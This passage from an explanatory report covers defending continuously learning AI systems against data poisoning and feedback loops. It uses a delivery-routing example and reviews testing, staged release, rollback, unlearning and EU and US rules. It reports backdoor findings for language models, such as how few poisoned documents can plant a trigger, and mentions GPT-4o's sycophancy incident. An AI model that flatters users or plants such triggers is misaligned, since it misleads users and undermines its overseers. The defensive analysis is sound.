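The operator should choose these measurements by group. It would have to check about 200 random crossings to get 20 by lorries, but only 20 if it selects lorries directly. This only works for groups the operator has thought of. Keeping the measurements current also means sending some lorries across a bridge with a 40-minute delay, and each one loses 30 minutes compared with the detour.

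Verification is much harder to scale for language models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for certified data providers and large, secure collections of human judgements, but they also estimate that little verified text exists. English Wikipedia has around 4 billion words, while a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. A developer who trained only on Wikipedia would lose most of the variety that makes a large model useful. It is more realistic to use verified data to check how a model treats rare groups than to replace all other training data with it.

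### Stricter rules for high-stakes advice

An operator can also choose the rule according to how much harm a mistake would do. In the roadworks example, a detour around a possible 30-minute delay saves time on average if the chance of that delay is above 23%, so the service can divert the vans on fairly weak evidence.

A false report that the bridge can carry heavier lorries than before could lead to a collapse, while waiting a day for an engineer does much less harm. The service could keep lorries away after one report but require the engineer's confirmation before letting them back. A single attacker could then force every lorry to take the detour until the engineer arrives. False alarms would also mostly affect lorry drivers, because few other vehicles could supply evidence to correct them.

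## Testing, releasing and reversing updates

Some bad reports will get past any practical combination of checks and robust rules, and the service will learn from them. The operator can still catch the resulting error before a new version reaches every unit, or reverse the update afterwards.

### Test data from outside the loop

Developers often test a model on reports held back from its training, but this fails if those reports contain the same errors as the training data. Suppose the service splits the 68 reports from the bridge, eight of them false, into two random halves. Each half contains about four false reports and averages about 10.6 minutes, so the test seems to confirm the wrong crossing time. A roadside sensor that measures every crossing, whatever the service advises, would show the true time of 4 minutes.

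A test on independent data can still miss a targeted change. If the company tests an update on 2,000 verified trips spread evenly over 1,000 roads, only two cross the bridge. An error of 6.6 minutes on each of those trips raises the average error by 0.4 seconds. Separate results for the busiest roads would reveal the problem, but an operator cannot test every case or test for a trigger it doesn't know about.

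Test data also become less useful each time the operator reuses them. If a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty such updates will pass. On Cursor's five-hour release cycle, a developer could test twenty updates in about four days. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of medical AI keep test data where developers cannot access them. It also asks how manufacturers will stop developers from learning too much about a test set through repeated use.

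### Releasing to a few units first

A small release can catch failures that appear only in live use, and it limits the harm they do. Suppose an update wrongly marks the bridge as closed, which delays each van by 6 minutes. With sixty vans an hour, the fleet loses six hours of driving time every hour if all of them follow the update, but only about 18 minutes if 5% of the fleet has it, because about three vans an hour are affected.

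A small test group may not reveal rare failures. Suppose 50 vans each make ten trips in a day without a serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, the failure rate after n trips without a failure could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, the full fleet, which makes 10,000 trips a day, would have about 60 serious failures a day.

It can also miss effects that depend on how many units follow the advice. Suppose the bridge really has a 20-minute delay, and the detour adds 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each van per hour that takes it. With three vans per hour, the detour adds 10.6 minutes, so each van saves 9.4. With sixty, it adds 22 minutes, 2 more than waiting at the bridge. The operator should therefore enlarge the group in steps and measure again after each step.

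Each step also has to last long enough for problems to show. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached all users within about a day, before the company had clearly recognized the sycophancy.

### A group that does not get the new advice

Traffic changes for many reasons, so comparing trips before and after an update can mislead. Suppose the average trip for updated vans falls from 42 to 40 minutes, but the school holidays began in the same week. If the average for a randomly chosen control group that kept the old version fell from 42 to 38 minutes, the new advice probably adds 2 minutes to a trip. The control vans follow the old advice, unlike exploring vans.

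The number of trips needed in each group is roughly

16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of trip times and δ is the difference the operator wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the trips are independent. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, detecting a 1-minute difference takes 1,600 trips per group, or just over three days for 50 vans. Detecting a 6-second difference takes 160,000 trips, or more than ten months.

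The two groups can affect each other. If the updated vans leave the bridge, it becomes less crowded and the control vans cross faster, which makes the new advice look worse than it is. If both versions keep learning from the same data, false reports make both worse, and the difference between them may stay small. The control version has to stay frozen or learn only from separate data for the test to expose poisoning.

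### Outcomes as well as approval

User approval did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy. Measures of outcomes are harder to improve just by pleasing users. For example, a routing service can record when parcels arrive, and the developer of a coding assistant can check whether accepted code still works a month later.

Average outcomes can hide harm to a small group, just as average ratings did for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect changes in performance for particular groups of patients and track adverse events for each update. It also asks how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not count as adverse events. Even with such monitoring, some harm appears too late to stop a release.

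When monitoring shows a change, the operator still has to find the cause. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, gives a rule of thumb: gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, meaning a natural change in a system's inputs, and abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack.

This could mislead an operator in both directions. The speed of a change is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The attacker who shifted the normal range at the bridge took seventeen hours and raised the average by about half a minute an hour at most. An operator who mistook this for drift might follow the agencies' advice to update the model regularly with current data, which would train it on the false reports. A real accident changes the delay abruptly, and one of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data field that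 switches from miles to kilometres, would also be abrupt.

### Comparing with a fixed old version

A system can slowly deteriorate and still pass every test if the operator compares each version only with the previous one. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. It aims to reduce false alarms while keeping the software's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, within a set margin of the original version's.

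The FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose sensitivity starts at 90%, the margin is 2 percentage points, and each update lowers sensitivity by half a point. Every update passes when compared with the previous version, but the fifth fails when compared with the original because sensitivity has fallen to 87.5%.

A fixed baseline also makes the decline easier to measure, because small losses add up. By the same sample-size formula, detecting a half-point drop from 90% takes about 57,600 episodes per version, but detecting a 2.5-point drop takes only about 2,300. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with dog images, the shift averaged less than 0.01 points a round, which is far too small to notice between consecutive versions.

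The original version is not enough by itself, because a bad update can undo earlier improvements and still match it. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each update with both the original and the last version. With the 2-point margin, the results could be:

| Original | Last version | New version | Against last | Against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 87.5% | Pass | Fail |
| 90% | 95% | 89% | Fail | Pass |
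| 90% | 91% | 92% | Pass | Pass |

All versions should run on the same recent cases. Otherwise the comparison mixes changes in the model with changes in the patients or traffic.

An old baseline version eventually becomes too easy to beat. If the roads have changed so much that it is now wrong by 5 minutes on average, a poisoned version that is wrong by 3 will look like an improvement, even if a clean one would be wrong by only 1. The operator can add a newer baseline alongside the old one after a careful audit. But if a baseline contains an error, a new version with the same error will still pass a comparison with it.

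### Rolling back

Rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can stop harm quickly, before anyone understands what went wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria or a plan for rollback, which is sensible because agreeing on criteria during an incident takes time.

Restoring an earlier model leaves the contaminated records in the data. Suppose the operator restores the 4-minute estimate at the bridge but leaves the 68 reports in the pool. If the next update runs before any van crosses, the service averages the same reports and closes the bridge again. If 60 vans cross first, their reports lower the average to 960 / 128, or 7.5 minutes, and the bridge stays open. Clean data can dilute poisoned data in an average this way, but Souly and colleagues found that it may do little against a backdoor. The operator should therefore stop automatic learning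 before rolling back, and keep it off until someone has dealt with the contaminated records.

Operators can also easily roll back too little. In the seventeen-hour attack, returning to the previous hour's version would lower the estimate by only about half a minute. Returning to the version from before the attack would remove all the false reports, but also everything the service correctly learned in those seventeen hours, such as the location of new roadworks. Restoring a model also doesn't undo what units have already done or written down. In a shared agent memory, for example, skills can remain after the records they came from are gone.

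### Tracing and retraining

To choose the right version, the operator needs to know which reports went into each one. The NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed, append-only database, in which every change to the data becomes a new entry and nobody can secretly change old ones. Before each training run, the operator checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator stops the run and audits the data.

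If van 17 turns out to have sent false reports since Monday, the operator can look up those reports, every version trained on them and the last version that wasn't. A signature on a report doesn't prove that the report is true.

The operator can then retrain without the bad reports. If the company uses the 50 voting models described earlier, it has to retrain only the one that learned from van 17's group, which is about a fiftieth of the work.

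Deleting the original reports may leave some of their effects in the data. A photo-tagging program may already have repeated the attacker's errors in its own labels, which will appear in the records under the program's name instead of the attacker's. To find these labels, the operator has to record which version of the program produced each one. Deleting eight false reports also does not recover the honest ones that the diverted vans would have sent, so the gap left by selective observation remains.

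Operators also rarely find all the poisoned data. When a user asks a company to delete personal data, the company knows which records to remove, and retraining without them is the ideal result. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining without the known records is not enough for poisoned data, because any poisoned records the operator missed can teach the new model the same trigger.

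The number of poisoned examples that remain may matter more than the share the operator finds. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the operator found 75% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough for Souly and colleagues to backdoor models of every size they tested. Partial removal works better for the average at the bridge, where deleting six of the eight false reports lowers the estimate from 10.6 to 5.8 minutes.

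### Editing the model instead

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which changes a trained model to reduce the influence of particular data. The evidence that it can remove poison is mixed.

Identifying all the poisoned data does not guarantee that a model can be repaired. *MUBox* (2025) compares repair methods on models whose owners have already identified the poisoned data. In one test, an attacker had changed some labels in CIFAR-10, the image set that Tran and colleagues also used. A method called PGU failed to preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, or from 5% to 10% of the training set. Results also varied considerably with the type of attack.

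*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods deteriorate rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Citing work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, it adds that they fail against adversarial corruption or large-scale poisoning. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for an operator who has found only some of the poisoned data. In their own tests, it lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for SSD, an earlier method. An operator would still have to check whether the trigger had stopped working.

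Sometimes the operator no longer has the training data at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose collecting a small set of examples with the same suspected kind of corruption. The operator briefly trains the corrupted model on them, which strengthens the fault, and then moves the model's weights in the opposite direction:

corrected weights = w − λ(w′ − w)

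Here w stands for the corrupted model's weights, w′ for the weights after the extra training, and λ for the size of the correction. If the extra training moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and λ is 2, the corrected weight is 0.38. The operator has to guess what kind of corruption to imitate, which is difficult if the model contains an unknown trigger.

An attacker can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users supply data chosen to slow later unlearning, then ask the company to delete that data. The attack applies to approximate methods whose running time depends on the data. An operator who relies on such a method should be able to keep an earlier version of the model in service while unlearning runs. A model edited by any method is a new version and needs the same tests and staged release as any other.

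### The EU AI Act

EU law addresses both feedback loops and data poisoning in AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The requirements below come from the European Commission's *Article 15* page, whose text predates the 2026 amendments. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter them by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

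These duties are binding but do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as such a change, which matters a great deal for systems that learn continuously.

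Many of the systems discussed so far, such as spam filters and ordinary navigation services, probably do not count as high-risk. The delivery company's routing service might count if it also assigned jobs to drivers, because Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the high-risk uses at work.

Article 15 sets no maximum share of poisoned data, error rate or test period. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to make a system robust, so it does not expressly require the ability to roll back updates. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers who follow these standards will be legally presumed to comply, but that the standards body was still working on them in July 2026. Mondaq adds that providers no longer have to use a Commission template for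 their monitoring plans, which gives them more freedom to choose what to measure.

Article 15's division between faults and attacks could also cause difficulties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a cause of non-adversarial changes in data, while the article treats poisoning as a cybersecurity matter. An attacker who closes the bridge and relies on selective observation to keep it closed uses both poisoning and a feedback loop. It is also unclear whether a registered user who submits dishonest ratings through the normal button is an "unauthorised third party" who exploits a vulnerability.

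### Guidance in the United States

A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize planned updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The current edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps all three parts of the plan.

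The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but they are based on a binding law. In the 2024 edition, the FDA says that a manufacturer may need a new application for changes outside the authorized plan. In its patient-monitoring example, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict a patient's instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot simply advertise this new use, because the plan did not cover it. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers commit to withholding any update that fails its acceptance criteria for reasons they cannot resolve.

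Manufacturers propose their own margins, update frequency and rollback criteria, and the FDA reviews the plan for each device. This review gives the agency more influence over individual updates than general advice would, but it covers only medical devices. The FDA also asks what controls would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data, but it doesn't prescribe any.

The guidance from the NSA and its partners covers a wider range of systems but is only advisory. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of those partners, encourages federal agencies and infrastructure operators to review it. The NSA and its partners consider fresh verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. A service that retrains every five hours would have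 to automate most of this testing.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data during training to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This is reasonable for errors in an average but probably offers little protection against rare triggers. They acknowledge that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering the data behind large general-purpose models. They give far more detail on keeping bad data out than on repairing a model already trained on it.

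The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary. It describes attacks, countermeasures and their limits, but does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. An operator can tolerate a higher risk of a late parcel than of a missed medical emergency, but still has to set a numerical limit before releasing an update.
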